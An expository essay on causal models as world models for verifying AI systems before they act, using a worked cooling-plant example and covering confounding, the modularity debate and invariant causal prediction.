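# Causal models that stay valid under intervention, as world models for verifying systems that act

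## Why a guarantee needs a model of what actions cause

A causal model describes what causes what in a system. It has a rule for how each quantity results from others, and these rules can be used to work out what would happen if someone intervened to change something. Statisticians and economists have built such models since the first half of the twentieth century, mostly to estimate the effects of treatments and policies. Researchers in AI safety have since taken them up because they want to prove, before an AI system acts, that the results of its actions will stay within agreed limits. Such a proof needs an account of how the environment responds to the system's actions, usually called a world model.

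Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the plan at length in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Besides the world model, their framework has a safety specification, which states precisely which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability, and a verifier, a procedure that proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification. They want these because testing alone can find failures but cannot rule them out. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants, also gives verification its own section among the priorities for building trustworthy systems.

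Formally, a policy π maps what the system has seen and done so far to probabilities over its next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next, because some uncertainty does not reduce to a single probability. The specification is a function ψ(π, m) with values between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or bounds that value. The system counts as "guaranteed safe" if the result falls in a permitted range.

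Both functions take m as an input, and neither takes the actual world. So the guarantee holds only relative to the world model, and a flawless proof about a false model guarantees nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and give a simple way to account for it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound shrinks quickly as n grows. With ε at one in a thousand, it is about 37% after a thousand steps. Because ε is the chance of error on the steps that the verified system will take, it can be large even when the model is almost perfect on the steps in its training data.

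The British research agency ARIA has funded a programme on this approach since mid-2024, and it is due to end in late 2027. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as revised in May 2026, describes planning tools whose recommendations would carry guarantees "relative to a formal model", along with run-time checks of whether incoming observations still fit that model. One of its example specifications sets an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. At most one of the two courses, taking the recommended action or doing nothing, will happen, so a world model used for this specification must correctly predict the effects of a course that nobody takes.

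### Six levels of world model

Almost anything that turns an action into a forecast could serve as a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would bring if it worked:

- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough credence to models that humans have already proposed, for instance in the scientific literature.
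- Level 3: one probabilistic causal model, or a distribution over several, perhaps produced with the help of machine learning, that human experts in the domain have audited in full.
- Level 4: models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law.
- Level 5: no world model again, this time because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

Causal models make up Levels 2 and 3, which are probably the highest levels within reach for a system that deals with people, markets or ecosystems. Dalrymple and colleagues name the immense amount of computing required as a main obstacle to Level 4, and they do not expect the highest rigour for social phenomena. They allow one system to mix levels, for example by using a stricter model for its sensors than for its users.

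The step from Level 1 to Level 2 is easy to underrate because a black-box simulator can forecast extremely well. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, describes the usual training. The simulator learns the distribution of the next state given the recorded history and the action that the recorded policy took, and it is trained only to minimize error on logged transitions. This objective does not separate the physics of the scene from the habits of the policy that produced the data. The mixture does no harm as long as the same policy keeps acting, but a safety guarantee concerns a new policy.

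### Replacing an equation

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the standard definition, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has background variables, whose values come from outside it; variables inside the model; a function for each inside variable; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function is called a mechanism, and so is the real process it describes.

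A cooling plant will do as an example. It has four variables:

- L = N₁, the heat load on the plant.
- V = L + N₂, the opening of the coolant valve. Operators watch the load and open the valve further when it is heavy, though not exactly in step.
- T = 2L − V + N₃, the temperature. Load heats the plant and coolant brings the temperature down.
- A = T + N₄, the reading on a temperature alarm.

The noise terms N₁ to N₄ are independent, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. All values are deviations from the ordinary level, so V = 0 is the usual valve opening and T = 3 is three units above the usual temperature. We assume equipment starts to fail at T = 3. In each equation, causation goes only from the right side to the left. Rearranging V = L + N₂ into L = V − N₂ is valid algebra, but the result is false as a statement about the plant, since turning the valve does not change the load.

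Now suppose the plant's logs contain V, T and A but not L, because the operators read the load off a gauge whose readings nobody recorded. L is then a hidden confounder, an unrecorded common cause of an action and its outcome that makes the correlation between them in the logs differ from the action's effect.

An intervention is an action that replaces one or more mechanisms, and do(V = 0) means setting V to 0 from outside. Bareinboim and colleagues work out an intervention's consequences in three steps, applied to the plant below.

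1. Strike out V = L + N₂ and write V = 0 in its place. Leave the other three equations alone. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this as surgery on the model: the valve no longer depends on the load, or on anything else.
2. For each possible setting of the noise terms, solve the equations in order, causes before effects. If the load is 1.5 and N₃ is 0.5, the temperature is 2 × 1.5 − 0 + 0.5 = 3.5.
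3. Add up the probability of all the settings in which the outcome of interest occurs. With V fixed at 0, T equals 2L + N₃, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 + 1 = 5. The chance that it exceeds 3 is 9.0%.

The first step, which matters most, assumes that someone can take control of the valve without changing the other equations. This assumption is called modularity, and philosophers dispute it.

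### What the logs give instead

An analyst who has only the logs and no equations would probably just pick out the hours when the valve happened to be at 0 and calculate how often the temperature went above 3, which gives 4.2%.

The two figures differ because operators opened the valve when the load was heavy and closed it when the load was light, so the hours with V = 0 mostly had moderate loads. Among those hours, the load has variance 1/2 instead of 1, and the temperature has variance 4 × 1/2 + 1 = 3 instead of 5. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which conditioning on a logged action also changes the distribution of the unrecorded variable among the remaining samples. For example, the hour from step 2 had a load of 1.5. If N₂ were 0, the operators would have opened the valve to 1.5, and the temperature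 would have reached only 2.0. The analyst would not find that hour among those with V = 0, but hours like it overheat when something holds the valve at 0.

The regression of temperature on valve opening looks even worse. Substituting the valve equation into the temperature equation gives T = L − N₂ + N₃ for the logged hours, and the covariance of this with V = L + N₂ is 1 − 1 = 0. The slope is therefore exactly zero, and a bigger log would only estimate that zero more precisely. The slope suggests that the valve has no effect, although opening it by one unit lowers the temperature by one. In the logs, each extra unit of opening comes with half a unit of extra load on average, which adds one unit of heat and cancels the cooling. The cancellation is exact because the example uses round numbers, and other numbers would give a slope that is wrong but not zero.

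Observing a variable's value and setting it to that value can lead to different predictions even without a confounder. When the alarm reads 0, the chance that the plant's temperature is above 3 is about 0.03%, so the reading is strong evidence that the temperature is not above 3. If the alarm is forced to read 0, the chance stays at 4.2%, the ordinary rate under the operators, because the alarm doesn't affect the temperature.

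The distinction between observing a value and setting it is neither new nor specific to plants. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) gives the textbook contrast between the average outcome if every unit in the population were given the value x and the average outcome among units that came to have x by themselves. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that the two operations differ, using a nearly minimal example. A hidden coin U comes up 1 with probability p, and both X and Y copy it. Observing X = 1 makes Y = 1 certain, while setting X to 1 leaves the probability that Y = 1 at p.

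The gap can also reverse a decision. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where doctors give treatment 1 to patients in the lower 80% of the age range and treatment 0 to the oldest fifth. The youngest patients recover on either treatment, a slightly older group, set here at 10% of all patients, recovers only on treatment 0, and the rest never recover. In the records, 37.5% of patients who got treatment 1 recovered, and none who got treatment 0 did. Yet giving everyone treatment 1 would cure 30%, while giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 40%. Their second toy case, a shop with an inventory manager, is closer to the cooling plant. The manager's unrecorded errors affect both the orders and the profit, and in the records the average profit is 0.1 a day whatever the stock or order. An automatic rule that sets the order from the stock level earns 0.82 a day in the same shop.

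### When seeing and doing agree

Often enough the simple count is right, and it matters to know when. Yang and colleagues prove a result for a single step of a system's operation. Write h for the recorded history before the decision, a for the action and s′ for the next state. Then p(s′ | h, a), the logged distribution, equals p(s′ | h, do(a)) under four assumptions:

- Consistency: when the action taken happened to be a, the outcome was the one that setting a would have produced.
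- Positivity: the logs contain action a, with some probability above zero, after history h.
- Modularity, here in the narrow sense that the intervention replaces the action's equation and no other.
- No hidden confounding: given h, the choice of action is independent of how things would have turned out under each possible action.

In the proof, both sides of the equality are averages over the hidden physical state u. Modularity keeps the mechanism that produces the next state from h, u and a the same in both, so only the weights can differ. The weight on each u is p(u | h) under intervention and p(u | h, a) under conditioning. If whoever chose the action used only h and some independent noise, the action adds no information about u beyond h, so the weights are equal and so are the two distributions. In the cooling plant, there is no recorded history and u is the load. The load has variance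 1 under do(V = 0) but variance 1/2 in the logged hours with V = 0, so the weights differ and the equality fails.

The theorem does not require u to be observed. Yang and colleagues stress that people often confuse hidden state with confounding. A state that the learner cannot see makes prediction uncertain, but it causes confounding only if the same unrecorded information also influenced the choice of action. If the plant's operators had set the valve at random, the hours with V = 0 would have been a representative sample of all loads, and plain counting would have given 9.0% even with L missing from the logs.

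Randomising the action is therefore one remedy. Recording the confounder is another. With L in the logs, an analyst can find the chance of overheating at V = 0 for each level of load and then average over loads in their ordinary proportions:

P(T > 3 | do(V = 0)) = Σₗ P(T > 3 | V = 0, L = l) P(L = l)

Because load is continuous, an integral replaces the sum. This formula is the backdoor adjustment, which Bareinboim and colleagues present as the next option when the assumption of no unmeasured confounder fails. It gives 9.0% for the plant.

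No one can tell from the logs alone whether a remedy is needed. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) shows this with two tiny environments. In both, a demonstrator sees a fair coin flip Z that the log omits, and sets the action A equal to Z. The outcome Y equals A in the first environment and Z in the second. Both logs are half (A, Y) = (0, 0) and half (1, 1), so no statistical test could tell the environments apart. Yet setting A to 1 produces Y = 1 every time in the first environment and only half the time in the second. A companion construction drops positivity by having the demonstrator always choose A = 0, which leaves the log compatible with any effect of A = 1.

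Bareinboim and colleagues prove a similar result for Markov decision processes, the standard formalism of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. If hidden confounding is possible, then for any environment with the usual causal diagram of such a process, there is another with the same logged transitions and average rewards in which interventions have different effects. The Markov property, which many practitioners rely on, does not solve this problem, because logged and interventional behaviour can both satisfy it. Determining what interventions do therefore requires information from outside the logs, such as knowledge of how the actions were chosen or of the underlying mechanisms.

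### A certificate for the cooling plant

Suppose the plant's owners want an automatic controller to operate the valve, but the controller cannot measure the load. They require that the temperature exceed 3 with probability at most 5%. The proposed controller holds the valve at 0.

Using a world model fitted to the logs, the verifier computes an overheating rate of 4.2%, and the controller passes. The actual rate in the plant is 9.0%, even though the specification was reasonable, the arithmetic was correct, and the world model matched the logged data perfectly. The results for other valve settings are below.

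| Valve setting | Chance that T exceeds 3, from logged hours | Chance that T exceeds 3, valve set from outside |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4.2% | 18.6% |
| 0 | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 1.3% |

The middle column is constant because valve and temperature are independent in the logs. Only settings above about 0.68 actually meet the specification. A safety margin would be an awkward fix, because the log-based figure is too low for some settings and too high for others. The errors are also worst at the settings a cost-saving controller would choose. If pumping coolant costs money, a procedure that looks for the cheapest setting with a valid certificate will close the valve as far as it can, because closing it carries no risk in the log-based model.

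Having the controller imitate the operators does not solve the problem either. The temperature exceeded 3 only 4.2% of the time under the operators, but the controller cannot see the load, as they could. If it draws valve settings at random from the operators' distribution, the temperature exceeds 3 about 12.8% of the time, which is worse than leaving the valve alone. Bareinboim and colleagues also warn about copying an expert who has information that the copier lacks.

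The structural model does better on every row of the table, and an owner who had it would reject the controller. Still, the 9.0% also depends on a model. It assumes that the equation for T keeps its coefficients of 2 and −1, and that the load keeps its old distribution after the operators have left. The controller could change either one. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, so that a safety record from the early years stops applying. Similarly, if the plant's owners trusted the automatic cooling enough to run their machines harder, and the average load rose by half a unit, the chance of overheating at V = 0 would go from 9.0% to 18.6% with every other equation unchanged. So which mechanisms have to stay fixed when a new system takes over the valve, and what reason is there to believe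 that they will?

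## Modularity: whether one mechanism can change while the rest stay the same

Economists met this question in the 1940s, because a government that changes a tax intervenes in an economy it knows mostly from records. In a 1944 monograph, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo called the property they needed "autonomy" and explained it with a car. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, quotes the passage at length. A driver could test a car on a flat, dry road, work out very accurately how its top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle, and then drive at any chosen speed. But that relation holds only while many others hold, so it might fail if some part of the car changed. The laws of thermodynamics, which also govern the engine, still hold whatever happens to the other parts.

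The relation between load and temperature in the cooling plant is like the one between throttle and speed. While the operators run the valve, each extra unit of load raises the temperature by one unit on average, because the load adds two units and the wider valve removes one. If something holds the valve still, the same unit of load raises the temperature by two. The figure of one depends on the operators as well as the machinery, so it stops being true when they leave. The equation T = 2L − V + N₃ is more likely to remain true, since it covers only how load and coolant affect the temperature.

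Haavelmo also tried to define degrees of autonomy. He considered the set S of all structures that might describe the economy in some practically conceivable situation, and the subset W of structures in which a given relation holds. The larger W is compared with S, the more autonomous the relation. He did not explain how to measure the size of either set.

Woodward (2008), in *Invariance, Modularity, and All That*, places Haavelmo in an econometric tradition that includes Ragnar Frisch, Robert Strotz and Herman Wold, and that Judea Pearl revived around 2000. Strotz and Wold had already represented interventions by the same kind of surgery as on the valve equation above. Pearl turned this into a general method of calculation. The method works as long as the manipulation leaves the other causal relationships alone, or changes them in ways the analyst knows.

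The plant's joint distribution is the product P(L) P(V | L) P(T | L, V) P(A | T). Surgery on the valve deletes the factor P(V | L) and keeps the other three. Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl, in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, prove that defining a causal model by this deletion rule is equivalent to defining it by modularity.

### Three claims that share a name

Woodward's 2008 definition, which Boone, in *Robustness and Modularity*, quotes, has two parts. Each equation must be invariant under some range of interventions on the variables on its right-hand side. And for each equation, it must be possible to intervene on the variable on the left so that only that equation breaks and the others stay as they were. As Boone points out, one condition holds within an equation and the other holds between equations. Discussions of modularity often add a demand that is stronger than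 either, namely that every variable can take any value whatever values the others have. In the plant, the three claims are:

- **Invariance to inputs.** The temperature equation keeps its coefficients of 2 and −1 when the valve or the load takes a new value.
- **Autonomy.** The temperature equation also keeps them when a controller replaces the operators' rule V = L + N₂ with a rule of its own.
- **Independent setting.** Someone could hold the valve, the load, the temperature and the alarm at any combination of values.

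A mechanism can stay the same across valve settings and still change when the operators leave. Suppose the operators also cleaned the heat exchanger. While they worked there, a unit of coolant lowered the temperature by one unit at every valve setting they tried. After they leave, dirt builds up and a unit of coolant lowers it by only half a unit. At V = 1, the chance of overheating is then 5.9% rather than the model's 3.7%, so a controller certified to meet the 5% limit exceeds it. Experiments on the valve while the operators were there would not have revealed the problem, because the coefficient depends on the cleaning rather than the valve setting.

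Two variables can be impossible to set independently even when the temperature equation is correct. For example, coolant (V) and a vent (W) might share the work of cooling, so that T = 2L − V/2 − W/2 + N₃, while one shaft turns both, so that W = V. If the model gives them separate knobs, a verifier could approve a controller that saves coolant by setting V = 0 and W = 2, with a predicted overheating risk of 3.7%. But because the shaft turns both, setting V = 0 also closes the vent, and the risk is 9.0%.

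The phrase "it must be possible to intervene" in Woodward's definition requires only that there be some clean way to change each variable. A safety guarantee needs the particular ways the system will change things to be clean, which the definition does not ensure.

### Hausman and Woodward's argument

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward think modularity is part of what we mean by causation. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), they connect it with the causal Markov condition, a principle that most software for finding causes in data relies on. The condition is that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its effects. In the plant's logs, for example, load and alarm have a correlation of 0.5, but the correlation disappears among hours with the same temperature, because temperature is the alarm's only direct cause.

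In outline, their argument runs as follows.

1. A causal claim differs from a claim of correlation because it implies what would happen if someone intervened. X causes Y if Y would change under a suitable intervention on X.
2. In a correct set of equations, each equation stands for a distinct mechanism.
3. If two mechanisms are distinct, some possible intervention disrupts one and leaves the other working. If no such intervention were possible, there would be a single mechanism, and writing two equations for it would be a mistake. So correct sets of equations are modular.
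4. Now hold the direct causes of X fixed. Whatever variation X still shows comes from its noise term. If that noise affects other variables only through X, and is independent of the other noise terms, it moves X just as an intervention would.
5. An intervention on X leaves everything except X and its effects unchanged. The remaining variation in X is therefore unrelated to X's non-effects, which is the causal Markov condition.

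For the alarm, the noise N₄ might be a flaw in the sensor that moves the reading up and down at random. Someone tampering with the sensor could also move the reading up and down, and neither the flaw nor the tampering would change the load.

Much depends here on how a "suitable" intervention is defined. Woodward's 2000 definition requires that the intervention change X, affect Y only through X, be uncorrelated with Y's other causes, and leave the relationships between Y and those causes unchanged. By this standard, replacing the operators who cleaned the heat exchanger is not a suitable intervention on the valve. The rule is sensible for deciding what causes what, but it excludes a change that still makes the plant overheat.

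Deriving the Markov condition from modularity also requires independent noise, so the model can't leave out any common causes. If we add an electricity meter M = L + N₅ to the plant, with noise like the rest, the valve and meter have a correlation of 0.5 in the logs, though neither causes the other. A model that omits the load L contains no common cause to account for this correlation, so the Markov condition fails. Modularity still holds, because taking over the valve doesn't affect the meter. We already know that the assumption of no omitted common causes is false for the plant's logs.

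### Cartwright's toaster and the sealed device

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, has been the most persistent critic of the argument. She accepts that an equation is a causal law if it stays correct under interventions on its inputs, but she rejects the further claim that each effect must be separately manipulable. In *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (Cartwright, 2007), she calls the first claim true and useful, and she has proved versions of it for linear systems without chance.

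Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, distinguishes two ways in which a set of causal laws could be modular. In the first, another possible set of laws differs only in the law for one effect, which is roughly what Pearl's surgery assumes. In the second, each effect has its own cause that can push it to any value while the rest of the system runs as usual. She sees no reason to think that the alternative laws required by the first always exist, but she mainly attacks the second. She calls linear systems of the second kind "epistemically convenient". Every quantity in them is a weighted sum of earlier quantities plus a term of its own, and these extra terms vary and are independent of each other. The cooling plant, with its N₁ to N₄, is epistemically convenient by construction.

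Cartwright's counterexample is a well-made toaster. Heat expands a sensor until it touches a trip plate, which completes a circuit. A solenoid then pulls back a catch and frees a lever, and the moving lever breaks the circuit and pushes the toast rack open. A bolt joins the lever to the rack, so the rack goes exactly where the lever takes it. Cartwright asks what special cause could move the rack alone, and where there would be room for it. No such cause exists while the toaster is intact, even though the lever clearly causes the rack to move.

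The example of a sealed device takes the objection further. Suppose a chain of mechanisms works only in a vacuum, inside a cover that no one can pierce without upsetting every link at once. Or suppose someone builds a bomb that cannot be defused. If separate manipulability were part of causation, then either nobody could build such things, or the events inside the cover would not be causes and effects, however closely they resembled familiar ones. Cartwright finds both options hard to accept. An undefusable bomb doesn't seem impossible in the way a perpetual motion machine is. She also finds it odd that whether C causes E should depend on how C comes about rather than on something between C and E.

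One explanation for the doctrine's appeal, which she credits to the philosopher Arthur Fine, is that its defenders treat a condition that would make causation easy to test as what causation consists in. She adds that the condition helps with testing less than it seems to. Suppose the only way to reach the plant's valve is through a door, and the draught from the door also cools the plant. Opening the valve by one unit then lowers the temperature by 1.3, of which 0.3 comes from the draught. An engineer who knows this can subtract the 0.3 and find that the valve's own effect is 1. An engineer with a draught-free route to the valve has nothing to subtract, but still has to know that. In drug trials, taking a pill can help patients by raising their hopes as well as by its chemistry. Researchers subtract the effect of hope by giving a control group a dummy pill, rather than looking for a way to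 give the drug without affecting patients' hopes.

I would call the draught the most useful of these examples for verification, except that the size of the side effects of an AI system's actions is rarely known. When it is known, the model can include the extra route from action to outcome, and its predictions will be right even though no clean intervention exists.

### Replies, and a screwdriver

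Hausman had already offered a defence of separate causes, which Cartwright reports and answers. He points out that the causes we usually mention are only part of the complete cause. The lever is a cause of both the rack's movement and the breaking of the circuit, but only the rack's movement also depends on the bolt. So the bolt may be the private cause that the rack needs. Cartwright replies that the bolt is part of what makes this machine the toaster it is, not one of the causes at work inside it. Even if we count the bolt as a cause, it has to vary, and to do so independently of the other private causes. In toasters that meet the design, the bolt is always in place, so it doesn't vary. Real factories sometimes produce toasters with loose bolts, but other parts may be loose in the same toasters, so the variation may not be independent.

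This disagreement is easier to understand if we consider what a person can do to the toaster. With a screwdriver, they can take out the bolt and move the rack by hand, and the lever will still break the circuit as before. That replaces only the rack's mechanism, which is all that Woodward's 2008 definition requires. Without a screwdriver, they can only pull the rack open, which also moves the lever and breaks the circuit. Replacing only the rack's equation gives the wrong answer in this case, because it implies that the lever stays where it was and the circuit stays closed. Whether the same three equations are modular therefore depends on whether the person has a screwdriver.

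I think the toaster example lets us conclude only that some intervention can usually change one mechanism without changing the others, as Hausman and Woodward argue, and that this intervention may not be available in practice, as Cartwright argues. The sealed device is a harder case for Hausman and Woodward, because using a screwdriver on it breaks the whole device. A defender of their view can still appeal to interventions that are possible only in principle. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, explicitly allows interventions that are physically impossible. This may save the concept of causation, but it doesn't help a verifier, because the system it checks will act only in physically possible ways.

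Hausman and Woodward replied formally in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). They concede that Cartwright had exposed gaps in the 1999 argument, leave most of her wider objections aside, and rebuild the central argument using what they call arrow-breaking interventions. As Kawalec reports the definition in *Cartwright’s Theorem and Procedural Approach to Causality*, such an intervention sets a variable's value regardless of its other causes and affects the rest of the system only through that variable.

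Hausman and Woodward also dispute Cartwright's claim that the Markov condition typically fails when a cause works by chance and produces by-products. Her standard example is a chemical factory in which a random process yields a product and a pollutant either together or not at all. The two stay correlated even when we know that the process ran. Hausman and Woodward doubt that factories contain this kind of basic chance. A fuller description of the process would presumably include whatever determines whether both appear or neither does, and the condition would then hold. Quantum physics offers examples that are harder to explain this way, such as a particle that breaks into two pieces that fly off in opposite but unpredictable directions. When the condition seems to fail in a model of a plant or a vehicle, a missing variable is the first thing to suspect.

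Steel (2006), in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, finds the rebuilt argument invalid and its conclusion substantially weaker than the Markov condition in any case. He traces the invalidity to the argument's version of modularity, which treats variables only in pairs and uses arrow-breaking interventions. A reformulated version is valid, but he doubts that it adds any real insight. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, also judges the proof invalid, and objects that its premise is about which relations pass a certain test, not about whether causes can be used to manipulate their effects. So a world model needs separate support for modularity and for the Markov condition, even though most causal software assumes both.

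Experimenters who knock out a single gene often see no change in the organism. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell concludes that living systems reorganize when a part is disturbed, so their mechanisms are not independent. Boone replies that many of these cases are feedback loops whose individual mechanisms stay intact. He distinguishes them from redundancy, as when an engine's backup carburettor takes over from a broken one. A model that included the backup would have predicted the takeover.

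### How far a mechanism's invariance extends

Woodward (2000) describes each relation as having a domain of invariance, the range of changes over which it continues to hold. For practical purposes, this is a better description than the one used so far, in which a mechanism either survives an intervention or does not.

Some relations are not causal because they fail under every intervention on their own variables. Woodward's example is the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. It would have stayed true whatever the weather in Paris, but putting a penny in the pocket would not have turned the penny into a dime. The relation between throttle and speed holds under some interventions. Pressing the pedal changes the speed, and within limits a driver can rely on this. But a hill, a headwind, a different fuel mixture or clean spark plugs will change the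 relation, and it will fail if the driver presses hard enough to break the pedal.

Above this minimum, relations can be more or less invariant. The ideal gas law PV = nRT describes how the pressure of a gas responds to changes in temperature or volume, but it fails when the gas is so dense that the size of the molecules and the forces between them matter. The van der Waals equation, (P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT for one mole of gas, has two extra constants to allow for both. It holds wherever the ideal gas law holds and in some conditions where that law fails, so it is clearly the more invariant of the two. (V here is the volume of the gas, not the plant's valve.)

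Comparing models is usually harder than this, because each may hold under changes that break the other. One model of the plant might hold for every valve setting but only with clean equipment, while another holds with dirty equipment but only near the usual settings. Counting the changes under which each model holds does not show which is better. Woodward's answer is that certain changes matter most in each science. Physicists, for instance, want their basic laws to hold when place or time changes. For a verifier, the obvious candidates are the changes that the system under test can make. A model of the plant that holds in every season and country is still a poor one for verification if it fails when the valve closes quickly.

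### Putting the interventions into the guarantee

It follows that "is this model modular?" is an incomplete question. The plant's four equations might be modular when a controller sets the valve through its usual motor and not modular when the controller does so by cutting power to the building. A guarantee therefore has to state the interventions for which it assumes modularity, and stating them takes more than naming a variable. For the plant, the list might read:

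- The controller sets V to any value from −1 to 2, using the existing motor.
- It changes the valve no faster than the operators did.
- It has no access to the load, the sensors or the alarm.
- Maintenance staff go on cleaning the heat exchanger on the old schedule.

The last entry is included because the coefficient of −1 depends on it, although it isn't an action of the controller. If the cleaning stops and the coefficient changes to −0.5, the valve has to be open to at least 1.36, instead of 0.68, to meet the 5% limit. Entries like this are the easiest to forget, because people rarely think of the cleaning rota as part of a cooling model until the cleaning stops.

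With the list in place, a verifier has to establish two things. The first is that the policy never does anything outside the list. This depends on the policy and its access to the plant, and engineers can often enforce it, for example with a mechanical stop that keeps the valve between −1 and 2. The second is that the equations for load, temperature and alarm hold for everything on the list. This is a claim about the plant, so inspecting the policy cannot establish it.

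A longer list covers more policies, including cheaper or cleverer ones, but each added entry is another way for the modularity assumption to be false. An empty list would remove that risk, but the model couldn't then certify any action. The plant's owners could reasonably start with a few valve settings close to those the operators used and extend the range as evidence comes in. That evidence has to come from periods when some mechanisms changed, such as after a new shift of operators started or the plant switched coolant suppliers, so that the engineers can see which other mechanisms stayed the same.

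## Invariant causal prediction: finding stable mechanisms from several environments

Statisticians use the word environment for each period or setting their data come from. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned the comparison of environments into an algorithm with a known error rate.

The algorithm takes one variable as its target, here the plant's temperature, and searches for the target's direct causes among the other recorded variables. The analyst has to know which environment each record came from, but doesn't have to know what changed between environments. The plant's engineers, for example, would only need to know that a new shift took over in March.

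### The assumption and the algorithm

Write Y for the target and X for the other variables. Peters and colleagues assume that there is a set S* of predictors such that, in every environment,

Y = g(X in S*, ε)

The function g and the distribution of the noise ε must be the same in all environments, and the noise must be independent of the predictors in S*. The predictors can have any distribution, and it can differ between environments. We can therefore predict Y from the predictors in S* by the same rule, with the same error distribution, in every environment. A set of predictors with this property is called an invariant set.

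This assumption does not mention causes, but Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of Y form an invariant set if nobody intervened on Y and there is no hidden confounder. The reason is that the environments then differ only in the equations for other variables, so Y's equation and its noise are the same in all of them. This is the modularity assumption again, applied to interventions that have already happened. In the plant, S* is {L, V} and g is 2L − V + N₃.

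The algorithm has three steps:

1. Test every subset of the predictors for invariance, including the empty set, at a chosen level α such as 5%. A test at level α rejects a truly invariant set with probability at most α.
2. Keep the subsets that the test did not reject.
3. Return the variables that all the kept subsets have in common.

With probability at least 1 − α, every variable it returns is a direct cause. To see why, consider only the test of S*, the set of all direct causes. S* is invariant, so the test keeps it with probability at least 1 − α. When that happens, S* is one of the sets being intersected, and the intersection cannot contain anything that S* lacks. Writing Ŝ for the returned set,

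P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ P(the test keeps S*) ≥ 1 − α.

With p predictors, the algorithm runs 2ᵖ tests, but it doesn't need the stricter significance level that so many tests would normally require, because only a mistake about S* can make it include a false cause. Mistakes about the other subsets affect how many of the true causes it finds.

### The plant in two environments

Suppose the plant now records the load, so the logs contain L, V, T and A. In environment 1, which is ordinary operation, the operators set the valve by V = L + N₂. In environment 2, a computer draws V from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of the load. The other equations are the same in both environments.

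Predicting temperature from the valve alone gives a slope of 0 in environment 1 and −1 in environment 2. Predicting it from the load alone gives slopes of 1 and 2, because in environment 2 the operators no longer offset half of the load's effect. Predicting it from the alarm alone gives 0.75 and 0.86. All the variables are normal, so a set is invariant exactly when the best prediction and the leftover variance are both the same in the two environments. The full list of subsets is below.

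| Predictors | Best prediction of T, environment 1 | Best prediction of T, environment 2 | Variance left over | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 3 and 6 | no |
| V | 0 | −V | 3 and 5 | no |
| L | L | 2L | 2 and 2 | no |
| A | 0.75A | 0.86A | 0.75 and 0.86 | no |
| V, A | 0.75A | −0.17V + 0.83A | 0.75 and 0.83 | no |
| L, A | 0.33L + 0.67A | 0.67L + 0.67A | 0.67 and 0.67 | no |
| L, V | 2L − V | 2L − V | 1 and 1 | yes |
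| L, V, A | L − 0.5V + 0.5A | L − 0.5V + 0.5A | 0.5 and 0.5 | yes |

Only {L, V} and {L, V, A} are invariant. They have L and V in common, so with enough data the algorithm returns exactly the two direct causes of temperature.

An engineer who had environment 2 would have little need for the algorithm, since a randomised trial shows the valve's effect directly. The algorithm is meant for less controlled changes. If environment 2 had been a new shift that opened the valve half as far for the same load, with V = L/2 + N₂, the same two sets would have been invariant. Peters and colleagues prove that, for almost all coefficient values, a single intervention is enough to identify the direct causes when it acts on the last direct cause in the causal order and every other direct cause affects that one. The valve meets this condition because the load affects it.

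The set {L, V, A} passes even though the alarm is an effect of temperature. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, works out when this can happen. If the environments differ enough, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of the target and none of its effects. For instance, adding the plant's electricity meter to {L, V} would give another invariant set, because the meter is not an effect of temperature. A set that contains an effect fails if some environment changes a mechanism on the path from the target to that effect. Nobody changed the alarm in either environment, so {L, V, A} passes, but relying on this set would be dangerous if a controller could tamper with the alarm.

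The extra set does not change the list of causes, but it makes their strength less certain. The algorithm gives a range for each coefficient by combining the confidence intervals from all the kept sets. The valve's coefficient is −1 in {L, V} and −0.5 in {L, V, A}, so no amount of data from these two environments would narrow the range to −1. Adding a third period with a noisier alarm would narrow it, because the best prediction from {L, V, A} would change and the test would reject that set.

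### When the answer is partial or empty

With one environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes the invariance test and the algorithm identifies no causes. Peters and colleagues show that adding environments never shrinks the set of causes the algorithm could find with unlimited data. But a new environment may not enlarge that set, depending on what changed in it.

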